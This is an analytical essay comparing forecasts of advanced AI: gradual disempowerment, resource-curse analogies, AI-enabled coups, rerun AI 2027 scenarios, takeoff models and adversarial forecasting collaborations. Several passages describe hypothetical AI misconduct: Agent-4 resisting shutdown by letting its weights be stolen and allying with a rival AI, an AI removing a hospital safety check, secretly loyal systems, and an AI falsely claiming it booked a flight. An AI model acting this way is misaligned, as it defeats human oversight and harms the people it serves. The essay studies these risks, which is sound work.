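5. AI companies use their wealth and their importance as taxpayers to influence politicians and public opinion. They ask for lower taxes and fewer limits on replacing people.
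6. If the government agrees, people have less money and influence with which to oppose the next request.

The fifth step is the most doubtful for a democracy, because voters can remove a government that neglects them. Retired people do little paid work, yet many democracies pay them generous pensions, partly because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but matter less. Politicians might depend on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them, and citizens might no longer understand the results. Automated security forces could also stop protests before they put pressure on anyone.

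This reply is plausible, but it adds assumptions. Redistribution weakens people much more if the government has also automated its offices and security forces. Pensioners have never faced that situation. The officials and soldiers in their countries are people who have parents and expect to grow old themselves. A country could therefore tax AI companies while keeping people in its army, courts and civil service, though other countries might gain an advantage by automating theirs.

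### Oil money and AI money

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays. The series expands on the incentive in Laine's story of 2025 to 2040, in which most people end up powerless, and compares AI with oil. Krugman (2026), in *Is America Suffering from the “Resource Curse”?*, defines oil rents as the value of the oil a country produces minus the cost of producing it. A government that lives on these rents has less need to tax its citizens, so it has less reason to make them productive through schools, roads and reliable courts.

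Drago and Laine expect AI that replaces workers to create the same incentive in a stronger form. Unlike an oil field, AI does not run out. Oil states also still need people to run the wells, the army and the government, but AI and robots could eventually do all of that work. They apply this reasoning to the common argument that some jobs will survive because customers prefer a human. Parents may well want human teachers, but the government would have less reason to pay for schools.

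Evidence from resource-rich countries is mixed. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining. Norway is a stable democracy with a sovereign wealth fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. In the Congo, an estimated 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine suggest that the intelligence curse will be taking hold when government revenues look more like those of resource states than those of the average rich country, but that indicator cannot distinguish Norway from the Congo.

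Norway already had a working democracy and an honest civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but relatively democratic ones did not. If AI income has similar effects, existing democracies are more likely to stay democratic than the word "curse" implies, provided they keep their institutions strong during the transition.

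Autocracies also vary in how well they provide for their people. From 1995 to 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, and autocrats had ruled both since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences largely to the threat of revolt, which led some rulers to win support by providing public services. Drago and Laine accept this explanation but think that AI surveillance and cheap drones could remove the threat.

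*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) oversimplifies the comparison by describing most citizens of Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela as living in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record. Its proposal to tax the use of AI still makes sense, because such a tax is easier to pass while governments still need their citizens' support. Norway's experience also favours acting early.

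None of these countries shows what happens when a government needs almost none of its people. Even Norway gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil, and Norwegians staff its army and government offices. Its success is good evidence that resource income alone doesn't destroy democracy, but weaker evidence that democracy would survive full automation. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that AI able to automate the whole economy would already be dangerous enough to make job losses a secondary concern.

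Competition among AI companies could also weaken the comparison with oil. A company collects a rent only if it can charge more than its costs. If many companies sell similar systems, they have to cut prices, and much of the gain goes to customers. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, describes who receives these gains as a hard economic question that depends on conditions in several markets. It cites work by Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib whose title states that AI is not a natural monopoly.

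But cheap AI helps people only while they have money to spend. Competition among AI companies wouldn't restore people's wages, and the owners of land, energy and chips might collect the rents instead. Competition would reduce the danger that one AI company becomes richer than most governments, but governments and employers might still stop needing most people.

### Who could seize power

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people may lose influence without anyone intending to take it. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines a case in which a small group sets out to take it. Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators rely on soldiers to fight and civil servants to run the government. These people can refuse, and AI that could do their work would remove that check.

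Davidson and colleagues identify three ways AI could shift this leverage. First, a head of state or another leader could have an AI workforce loyal only to them, and so no longer depend on the consent of officials and soldiers. Second, someone who helps develop a system could give it a secret loyalty and gain leverage over every institution that later relies on it. Third, a few people in a company or government could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than human experts at strategy, persuasion or weapons development, which would give them an advantage over the courts, legislators and rivals who would normally restrain them.

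Davidson described three routes to power in Wiblin's *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025). A group might take over an existing army or build its own force, or an elected leader might use AI to dismantle checks and balances. The last route fits a slow scenario best because it could proceed through many small steps, each with a legal justification. To guard against this, *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends that emergency AI powers expire automatically and that independent boards have the right to revoke them.

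Slower progress would still help. Wiblin lists automated AI research and the speed of improvement among the factors that raise the risk, and slow progress gives competitors time to catch up with any one company. But Davidson and colleagues distinguish concentration of power between AI projects from concentration within them, and competition mainly addresses the first. Ten equally advanced companies offer little protection if a president can command the whole government's AI systems, or if each company's chief executive can secretly redirect its systems.

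Alignment is not enough either if it only means that AI obeys whoever is in charge, because such a system would help them carry out a coup. Soldiers and officials can refuse to take part in a coup today, and AI that refused unlawful orders would preserve some of that protection. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies adopt rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and give several parties access to their best systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

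One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that a human coup would also make an AI takeover easier. To seize power, the coup's leaders would have to trust their AI systems, and they couldn't easily use other people to control those systems at the same time. So a slow scenario that begins with one person seeking power might still end with no human in control.

### Whether voters and owners could change course

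Voters and owners might use aligned AI to prevent these outcomes. *How to Count AIs* treats the remedy as largely political, since people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. AI could also help them use that power better. A voter could ask a trustworthy system how a new law would affect ordinary people's influence, and a shareholder could use it to check what a company's managers were doing. Shulman's reply to Christiano also applies here, because people with fairly well-aligned AI could use it to improve their institutions.

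Kulveit and colleagues agree that AI could help, and suggest developing AI delegates that represent people's interests. But understanding the problem may not be enough to solve it. A company may know that handing decisions to AI weakens people in the long run, and still do it because its competitors will. Likewise, if cautious countries grow more slowly, the strongest economies could be those whose citizens have the least influence. Everyone would benefit from an agreement in such cases, so it matters a lot whether AI makes agreements easier to negotiate and enforce. Kulveit and colleagues propose research on tools for bargaining and cooperation, but they think no one yet has a concrete and plausible plan.

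Owning capital may not protect people for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth but lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats' descendants were not destitute, so the example is better evidence for relative than for absolute disempowerment. Public funds like those in the Foresight Institute's tool AI pathway might avoid the aristocrats' mistake of holding the wrong assets.

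Others expect people to resist long before they lose their influence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption build up until society collapses. He argues that both include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out most of the conflict that usually accompanies major technological change, such as the Luddites' attacks on textile machinery in 1811 and 1812. He also notes that Hollywood writers have already gone on strike to demand limits on AI, and that skilled professionals may be better able to organise than earlier displaced workers.

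A small calculation shows why the missing feedback matters. Suppose every percentage point of influence that people lose leads to a further loss of *g* points, after allowing for whatever resistance it provokes. As long as *g* is below 1, an initial loss of one point grows to

1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1/(1 − *g*) points.

The total is 2 points if *g* is 0.5 and 10 points if it is 0.9, so when *g* is below 1, losses in one system can worsen losses in another without ending in total disempowerment. If *g* is 1 or more, the losses continue until something outside the loop stops them. Kulveit and colleagues give many reasons why *g* might be large but do not estimate it, and Jedlička does not estimate how much resistance would reduce it.

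Resistance has often failed to stop new technology, and Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the Luddites and later machine-breakers were often short-lived. His argument from differences between countries is stronger. The European Union has strong workers' rights and social security, China's government controls both companies and public debate, and the United States leaves more to the market. He expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different effects in each, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe the final loss of influence as global. They could answer that competition will eventually force every country to follow the least cautious, but whether it does depends on how much growth or military strength a country gives up by keeping people in important roles.

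Jedlička doesn't expect resistance to make the transition peaceful. People who depend on AI companies for their living might form one political bloc, and people who have lost work or independence another. He suggests the most serious disruption could come from the expectation of very advanced AI, before anyone has built it. A frightened government might then give itself emergency powers, which would make a coup by the elected leader more likely.

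### Models and measurements

Formal work so far does not resolve the dispute. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents gradual loss of control as a flowchart in which AI becomes capable enough for widespread use, people lose their jobs, and eventually they can't afford basic necessities. The flowchart makes it easier to see where a government could intervene, for instance by paying an income to people who lose their jobs, but estimating how likely each step is requires further evidence. Jedlička also discusses a 2025 model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama in which AI improves itself until it reaches a technological singularity. They assume "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources, so the model can't show whether strikes, laws or wars would stop the process.

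Kulveit and colleagues propose many measures, including the share of GDP that AI produces, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the proportion of popular culture that people create. They admit that measurement is difficult because there is no outside standard for how well a whole society serves its members. Some of their indicators are also ambiguous. They suggest using the complexity of legislation to judge whether people can still understand the law, but laws can become more complex without AI. If AI's share of corporate decisions rises, managers might have lost control, or they might have delegated routine decisions that they could resume making at any time.

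Researchers have also begun to look for disempowerment in people's real conversations with language models, as in a 2026 study cited by *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026). Such studies can show whether users hand over their judgement, but not whether governments have stopped needing citizens. To test that claim, researchers could compare groups whose work AI replaces early with groups whose work it replaces late. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments should become less responsive to the groups affected early, even where their members vote as often as before. The result would be hard to interpret while AI's effects on employment remain small, and by the time it was clear, the people affected might have less power to act on it.

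## The assumptions that separate the scenarios

Two scenarios can reach similar endings from very different assumptions. Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment can end almost as badly as *AI 2027*, even without a sudden jump in capability or a disobedient AI. The table compares the main scenarios on seven assumptions. A dash means the assumption plays little or no part.

| Scenario | AI research automated | Limit from experiments and computing | Leader's advantage | Diffusion | Attack and defence | Alignment | Institutions |
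|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | During 2027 | Real, but research still speeds up enormously | Decisive | Fast after superintelligence | Attack wins | Fails | Race, then hand over power |
| Hanson's ems | Once ems are cheap | — | About a year at most | Months or years | — | Ems start as copies of sane people | Self-interest restrains owners |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Gradually | Strong | Small | Decades | Prepared defenders gain more | Matters less than control | Adapt and build resilience |
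| Erdil and Barnett | After much ordinary work | Strong | — | Job by job, over years or decades | — | — | Public opinion shifts as jobs go |
| Korinek and Suh, AGI scenarios | With all other work, in 5 or 20 years | — | — | Immediate | — | Assumed | Could slow automation |
| Laine | Largely by 2028 | Strong | Under a year | Slow at first | Good cyber defence, poor defence against viruses | Succeeds | Protect jobs, then neglect people |
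| Buterin | As in *AI 2027*, for argument's sake | As in *AI 2027* | Small enough for others to defend themselves | Defences in place by 2030 | Defence deters attack | May fail in the leading AI | Keep security local |
| Kulveit and colleagues | — | — | — | Broad, driven by competition | — | Can succeed | Stop needing people |

A scenario with a dash in a row can be compatible with one that makes a definite claim there. For example, Korinek and Suh could be right about wages and Buterin right about viruses. A reader can also accept one entry in a row and reject the next. Kokotajlo and his co-authors invited people to branch off from their story wherever they thought it first went wrong, and changing one assumption at a time shows which ones the ending depends on.

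### Changing one assumption at a time

Experiments might limit AI research more tightly than Kokotajlo's team expects. In June 2027 of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses only 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3, but 25% for experiments, and algorithms improve ten times faster than usual. If a shortage of experiments capped the speed-up at 5, five years of human research would take a year instead of the ten weeks it takes at a speed-up of 25. Rivals and governments would then have far more time to respond, which would weaken several later steps in the scenario as well.

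Slow diffusion alone does much less. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander separates obstacles to AI progress, such as a shortage of computing power, from obstacles to automating the economy, such as regulations and the time needed to build factories. If both are strong, the result resembles Erdil and Barnett's gradual waves of automation. If only the economic obstacles are strong, a company can still develop superintelligence in its data centres while the world outside looks much the same. Alexander expects companies to release few new models during an intelligence explosion, because they would rather use their computing power to speed it up.

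Slow diffusion could still delay the explosion by depriving OpenBrain of money. The company earns $35 billion in 2026 but spends $40 billion on computing, so it already depends on investors. Slow adoption would also lengthen the period after superintelligence when an AI still needs people to run power stations and factories. Alexander's example of a fast industrial conversion is Willow Run, a plant that was producing a bomber an hour three years after the US government asked Ford to build it. In the scenario by Kokotajlo's team, superintelligence manages a comparable conversion in about one year, and Alexander admits to doubts about that. If the conversion took ten years, people would have longer to discover that the AI was misaligned, though the AI would also have longer to win their trust.

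The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) reruns the story with two American rivals only one month behind OpenBrain. The companies compete, so they sell powerful systems sooner. One system removes a safety check from hospital software and four patients die, which makes the public and the government more watchful. Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights and joins forces with China's leading AI. But one of the American rivals has an aligned AI, Elara-3, and the President moves most of OpenBrain's computing power to that company. The AIs eventually agree to leave Earth alone and divide the rest of the universe, and Elara-3 and its human allies get a quarter of it.

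People keep the Earth in this version because one of the rivals solved alignment. Steven, who wrote it, says he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. He also made the government more competent and had Agent-4 resist shutdown, so the story doesn't isolate the effect of competition. If Elara-3 had been misaligned too, the three AIs could have divided everything among themselves.

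*AI 2027 response* questions whether rival AIs could form an alliance. In the original story, the American and Chinese AIs design a joint successor that serves both. But an AI's values may be so entangled with the rest of its design that neither side could be sure of passing them on to the successor. The two might prefer to fight, or to gamble on which of them survives. People might be no safer in a war between superintelligences than under the alliance.

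If Agent-4 were aligned and nothing else changed, OpenBrain would have an obedient superintelligence before anyone else. Alexander compares this with being the only country that has nuclear weapons. The leader has a reason to use its advantage before it disappears, perhaps to replace a hostile government without bloodshed, and the country in second place has a reason to bomb the leader's data centres first. Alignment also doesn't settle who gives the AI its orders. In *AI 2027*, American officials plan to seize the data centres of OpenBrain's domestic rivals if that is necessary to beat China. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50% and weaken the companies best placed to check it at home.

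Better defences may not help much if they cover only some kinds of attack. Steven points out that a misaligned AI can concentrate on whichever field favours the attacker, whether biology, hacking or manipulation. An aligned AI may also have to ask permission before it acts, while its opponent breaks laws freely. But an aligned AI does not have to keep a false story consistent, and it can expect human help if people work out which AI to trust.

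Cautious institutions would struggle too if takeoff stayed equally fast. Alexander thinks such a pace would leave no time for safety laws or a mass campaign, so safety would depend on a few people inside the company. With China two months behind, a pause of more than two months would give up the lead unless China paused too. Kokotajlo and Larsen now want to slow takeoff itself. According to Axios, they argue that this would ease several problems, including loss of control, unprepared governments, concentrated power and mass unemployment.

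### From a lag in months to a gap in capability

How much a rival's lag matters depends on how fast AI is improving. If capability doubles every *D* months, a rival that is *L* months behind trails by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*).

If capability doubles every four months, the leader is twice as capable as a rival four months behind. The gap is 16-fold if capability doubles every month and 256-fold if it doubles twice a month. A three-month lag, which Kokotajlo thought would leave more hope for defence, gives gaps of 1.7-fold, 8-fold and 64-fold at the same three speeds, so no fixed number of months is safe in every scenario.

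"Capability" here means any quantity that doubles steadily, such as the computing power that today's methods would need to produce an equally good system. An AI with a 256-fold lead on that measure isn't necessarily 256 times more dangerous, and defenders may need only a small part of what the attacker knows. The calculation still shows that Buterin's defensive scenario depends partly on takeoff speed. Defenders also need time to install what they invent, so slow diffusion adds to their lag.

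The formula assumes that the lag stays the same. In *AI 2027*, China is two months behind in August 2027, and its AI speeds up algorithmic research tenfold, compared with 25-fold at OpenBrain. Each month OpenBrain makes 25 months of ordinary progress and China makes 10, so the gap grows by 15 months of ordinary progress. Theft or shared research could shrink it again, as could a limit on how good software can become, because the leader would reach the limit first and the others could catch up.

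The same reasoning applies to models that anyone can download. In the story, Astral Codex Ten puts them one or two years behind the leading companies, and the whole intelligence explosion takes about that long, so when the leaders pass human level, the open models are only somewhat better than the best systems of 2025. If the explosion took ten years, a two-year lag would be a fifth of it, and open models could help people defend themselves.

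### Which inputs move the models most

In a sensitivity analysis, a researcher changes one input of a model and records how much the result changes. The published analyses are mostly about the automation of AI research and what limits it. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the models behind *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will automate coding and how quickly it will then develop research taste, meaning good judgement about experiments.

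The coding forecast relies on AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. The forecast date depends heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon comes faster than the one before. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, switching from an accelerating trend to a steady one delays automated coding by five years, to 2034. If the steady trend instead uses the recent doubling time of about four months, the date is 2030.

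Thomas Kwa examined the same input in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. He found that changing this input, which controls the acceleration, could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. He doubted that anyone could estimate the input well, because time horizon is too poorly defined.

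The speed of takeoff depends crucially on how long each doubling of research speed takes compared with the one before. If the first doubling takes three months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the last, as in the old model behind *AI 2027*, ten doublings take about ten months. If each takes 1.2 times as long, ten doublings take about six and a half years. In the newer model, 1.2 is the middle estimate when only research taste improves, but successive doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. Most of the change from the old model comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI acquires research taste. The team bases that estimate on how fast AI has moved through the human range on other tasks, which may be a poor guide.

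These figures leave out growth in computing power and further gains from automated coding, both of which shorten takeoff. After adjusting for what the model omits, Lifland gives a 30% chance that superintelligence follows automated coding within a year and a 60% chance that it follows within three.

With Lifland's middle settings, the new model puts the date for a superhuman coder five years later, in December 2031 instead of January 2027. The project attributes about two of those years to a smaller boost to research before AI fully automates coding. It attributes about one year each to slower growth in computing and staff, the need for experiments, and revised estimates of other inputs.

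Kwa's own model has eight inputs instead of 33. Its central equation is

*S*′ = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ* × *S*^(1 − *β*).

Here *S* is the efficiency of AI software and *S*′ is how fast it improves. *L* is human labour, *C* is computing power, and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. When AI does 90% of the tasks, people concentrate on the remaining 10%, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much human labour. The exponents *α* and *ζ* set the returns to labour and computing, and a larger *β* means improvements become harder to find as software gets better.

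In Kwa's middle forecast, AI does 99% of AI research in 2032. That date depends most on *β* and on how much AI must improve to automate more tasks. Setting *β* at 0.9, near the top of his range, delays the date only to 2034. Slow automation delays it to 2036, but only if AI has to become about 37 times more efficient to go from doing 50% of the tasks to 73%. The relative importance of labour and computing hardly matters, because both grow quickly.

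That last result leaves the dispute about experiments open. Kwa fixed the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing at 1, where no ceiling exists, so his sensitivity analysis couldn't show how much that assumption matters. He argues that a slightly lower value would make little difference, since the ratio of labour to computing changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period that matters. That is reasonable for an elasticity of 0.9, but at 0.7, the figure Erdil and Barnett borrowed from manufacturing, 100 times the research effort gives less than half the speed-up it gives at 1.

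Kwa calls his inputs educated guesses and says he spent about 15 hours on the work. He still concludes that any reasonable model will show superhuman AI researchers arriving before 2036, unless people deliberately slow AI or unless progress "hits a wall". He means that growth in computing and staff slows around 2030 and developers find no new methods worth spending on. Many sceptics expect something like that, so they disagree with his inputs more than with his equation.

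Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* also gives a central role to how fast improvements become harder to find. Its other inputs include how far software can improve before it reaches fundamental limits. None of these three models covers alignment, hostile rivals or elections, so they can't show whether research speed matters more than politics. The Centre for Future Generations varied such factors systematically when it built five scenarios, but scenarios show a range of outcomes without ranking their causes. The closest to a broader ranking is the AI Futures Project's judgement that its story about competing AIs depends more on takeoff speed than on the starting date. It expects much the same events if the story begins in 2030 or 2035.

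### Disagreements about facts and about words

Some differences between forecasts come from how the questions are worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by the AI Futures Project, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median for when they would be able to do every occupation was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, a real difference between the two milestones is unlikely to explain the whole 69-year gap, and the answers probably depended heavily on the wording.

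The term "AGI" causes similar confusion even within a single story. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain announces AGI in July 2027, when its best human researchers are still better than its AI at some kinds of research planning. Two readers could agree on every event that year and still disagree about whether AGI arrived in July or some months later. Kokotajlo's team now mostly avoids the term in its forecasts and uses narrower milestones, such as an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff.

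The word "normal" is harder to replace. Thompson lists bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs, an unsafe early period and arms races among the normal effects of a new technology. On that reading, a market crash or a wave of cyberattacks would not show that AI is abnormal. But he thinks the dispute is about more than a word, because the other side expects AI to build better AI, whereas cars never redesigned themselves. Whether AI can build better AI without long delays for experiments is a factual question.

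Writers also use "alignment" to mean different things. Laine counts alignment as successful when AI follows its owner's instructions, but Davidson and his colleagues want AI that refuses to help its owner stage a coup. Two people who both expect alignment to succeed may therefore expect very different outcomes.

Lifland and Kapoor debated their scenarios in May 2025. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, both wanted AI companies to be more open about what their models can do and wanted governments to prepare for job losses. Their disagreement about human oversight can be stated without the words "AGI" or "normal". Kapoor expected people to keep an important role in monitoring AI and checking its work, whereas Lifland thought AI would soon do that better too.

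## Whether writing rival scenarios helps people find what they disagree about

Lifland and Kapoor's disagreement about human oversight concerns AI systems that nobody has built yet. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on automating AI research. Kapoor, the computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini and Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team attended. Over two days they tried to find strong disagreements about near-term questions, which could be checked sooner. They later wrote, in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, that they were "quite surprised when the effort failed".

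Carlini then brought the two sides together to write an essay on what they agreed about. He drafted it from his conversations with the others, and Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland, Kapoor and Narayanan revised it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. They published it in November 2025, with eleven points of agreement.

### What the two camps agreed on

The agreements that carry dates are the easiest to check.

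| Date | What both camps accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 or 2028 | One AI system might outscore human experts on every capability benchmark reported for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 | How well such scores predict success at real work |
| Early 2029 | The world will probably look much as it did in 2025, with people doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently | How soon afterwards this will change |
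| End of 2029 | AI might still be unreliable at simple errands, such as booking a flight on an ordinary website | Whether a fix will take years or much longer |

Scores on several of these benchmarks have risen steeply since November 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, even if the scores are high. Kokotajlo's team accepts a gap between benchmarks and real work but thinks it is smaller than Narayanan and Kapoor do. The team treats tests of AI research skills, such as RE-Bench, as important evidence of how close automated research is.

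Booking a flight to Paris is a test of reliability. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient flight but won't book one to London by accident. The six authors thought that in 2029 an AI might still get lost on the website, book nothing and then claim that it had booked the flight. Kokotajlo's team expects developers to fix such faults within ten years, perhaps five, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer.

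Some of this agreement is weaker than it looks, because it concerns what *could* happen. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* gives the example of a die on which one face certainly has a star, three others may have one, and two have none. Someone who counts only the known star will put the chance of rolling a star at 1 in 6, while someone who counts every face that could have one will put it at 4 in 6. Likewise, two people could sign a statement that it is possible for AI to top every benchmark by 2028, even if one thinks the chance is 15% and the other 80%. The expectation for early 2029 is a firmer agreement because it concerns what will *probably* happen, although Kokotajlo's team accepted it "only barely".

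That expectation also needs a clearer definition before anyone can score it. If researchers choose a theorem and an AI proves it alone, some readers will call this an independent discovery and others won't.

Both camps consider alignment unsolved and want control methods that would work even on unaligned systems. They oppose giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres, and they want independent auditors to examine the most advanced models. Kokotajlo's team adds that handing important decisions to AI might make sense one day if developers could rigorously show that it was aligned or under adequate control. Both camps think a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, though Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect one.

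The most useful points of agreement are conditional claims. Kokotajlo's team accepts that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI is close. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, their framework will have failed or stopped being useful. They also acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to repeatedly improve itself.

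This removes much of the disagreement over the word "normal" and leaves a dispute about the way strong AGI could arise. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can't build it in a laboratory by enlarging language models, because it would need feedback from the real world over a long period. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think automated research will probably produce it within ten years.

The joint essay is good evidence that rival authors can find such a dispute, but weaker evidence that writing scenarios helps them do it. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* gave the two camps a reason to meet, but the agreements came from months of conversation, with Carlini, who had written neither work, as the go-between.

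### Why new evidence may not settle the dispute

Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describe what happened at the workshop in more detail. Participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds:

- **Explosion.** AI does a growing share of the research, and each improvement speeds up the next. A productivity gain of 20% becomes tenfold, then a hundredfold.
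- **Fizzle.** AI does a growing share here too, but the same effort yields less and less, and capability levels off early.
- **Amdahl's law.** AI speeds up some tasks enormously but can't do others, and those hold back the whole process. The name comes from a rule about bottlenecks in computing.
- **Expanding pie.** Each time AI takes over some tasks, researchers find that further progress needs new kinds of work that only people can do.

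All four begin with AI doing more and more of the work, so early automation does not distinguish between them. Toner and colleagues add that each camp can explain away evidence against its view. In 2025, AI systems were poor at operating a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could treat this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer. If AI automates more research tasks, the person who expected slow progress can answer that these were the easy ones to specify and check.

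Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar difficulty in their September 2025 guide. One section is about why it is hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*, and another is about how hard it is to understand one worldview while committed to a different one.

Toner and colleagues still think better data would help. They suggest tracking how often people have to review an AI's research, how large a task companies delegate to it, and whether human researchers keep moving to new kinds of work. This last measure could help distinguish the expanding pie scenario from the explosion scenario. They also want to know whether AI that is good at AI research can learn other jobs from few examples. If it can, automated research could affect the rest of the world quickly. If each new field requires costly data and slow trial and error, governments would have some time between the automation of AI research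 and its wider effects.

Much of this information is inside AI companies, and some of it may arrive too late. For example, managers might keep employing researchers who no longer contribute much, so employment figures could look normal after the work had changed.

A sceptic can also commit to a test in advance. According to a reader's comment beneath *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked straight out of the box in 2025 or 2026. The test is one-sided, because the absence of such an assistant is little evidence against the view of Kokotajlo's team, which wouldn't be surprised if AI still failed at errands in 2029.

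### Eight weeks of structured disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people in an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people who disagree, to find the sources of disagreement about AI risk. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and two experts on AI or its risks. The concerned group had eleven such experts. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

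The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking online and by video. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
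| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even the small change among the concerned participants was not clearly due to the discussions. Six of them lowered their estimates, and three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

Both groups searched for cruxes that could be settled by 2030. The best one for narrowing their disagreement was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%. Near-term economic effects, which feature in many rival scenarios, were not strong cruxes, and neither was progress in many AI capabilities.

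The two groups were also uncertain about different things. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. A result that reassured one group might therefore not change the other's views.

A short calculation shows why near-term cruxes are hard to find. Suppose Ann gives a catastrophe a 20% chance and Ben gives it 1%, so they are 19 points apart. Both think a certain event has a 50% chance of happening by 2030.

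| | Ann | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| If the event happens | 30% | 1.5% | 28.5 points |
| If it does not | 10% | 0.5% | 9.5 points |

The two possible gaps average 19 points, the same as the gap Ann and Ben started with. As long as they agree on how likely the event is, other numbers can't make the average smaller, because each person's possible later estimates must average to their present one. One of the two outcomes might still bring them closer.

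The result changes if they disagree about how likely the event is. Suppose Ann gives it an 80% chance and Ben gives it 20%. If it happened, Ann would move to 24% and Ben to 3%, a gap of 21 points. If it didn't, Ann would move to 4% and Ben to 0.5%, a gap of 3.5 points. Ann therefore expects an average gap of 17.5 points and Ben expects one of 7, so both expect to end up closer together.

Kokotajlo's team and its critics therefore have less reason to expect near-term events to bring them together, because their forecasts for the next few years are similar. Rosenberg and colleagues had seen the same pattern in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, where experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments in AI but not about extinction.

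The project did much better at identifying what the two groups disagreed about than at resolving it. Both groups expected AI to surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The sceptics' median probability for this was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. The sceptics put the chance of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. They differed far more about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

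According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the groups also differed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. It is encouraging that these disagreements, identified through forecasting questions, closely match the assumptions about takeoff, alignment, defence and institutions that separate the scenarios.

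The institute found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so a simple misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. But one reader of its summary noticed that the sceptics' description of the concerned position left out the concerned participants' first point, which was that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely.

The project didn't test scenarios, so its results don't show that they are useless. The institute lists as an open question how important different "stories" of AI going well or badly are within each group. The sample was also small, with 22 people, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed strongly.

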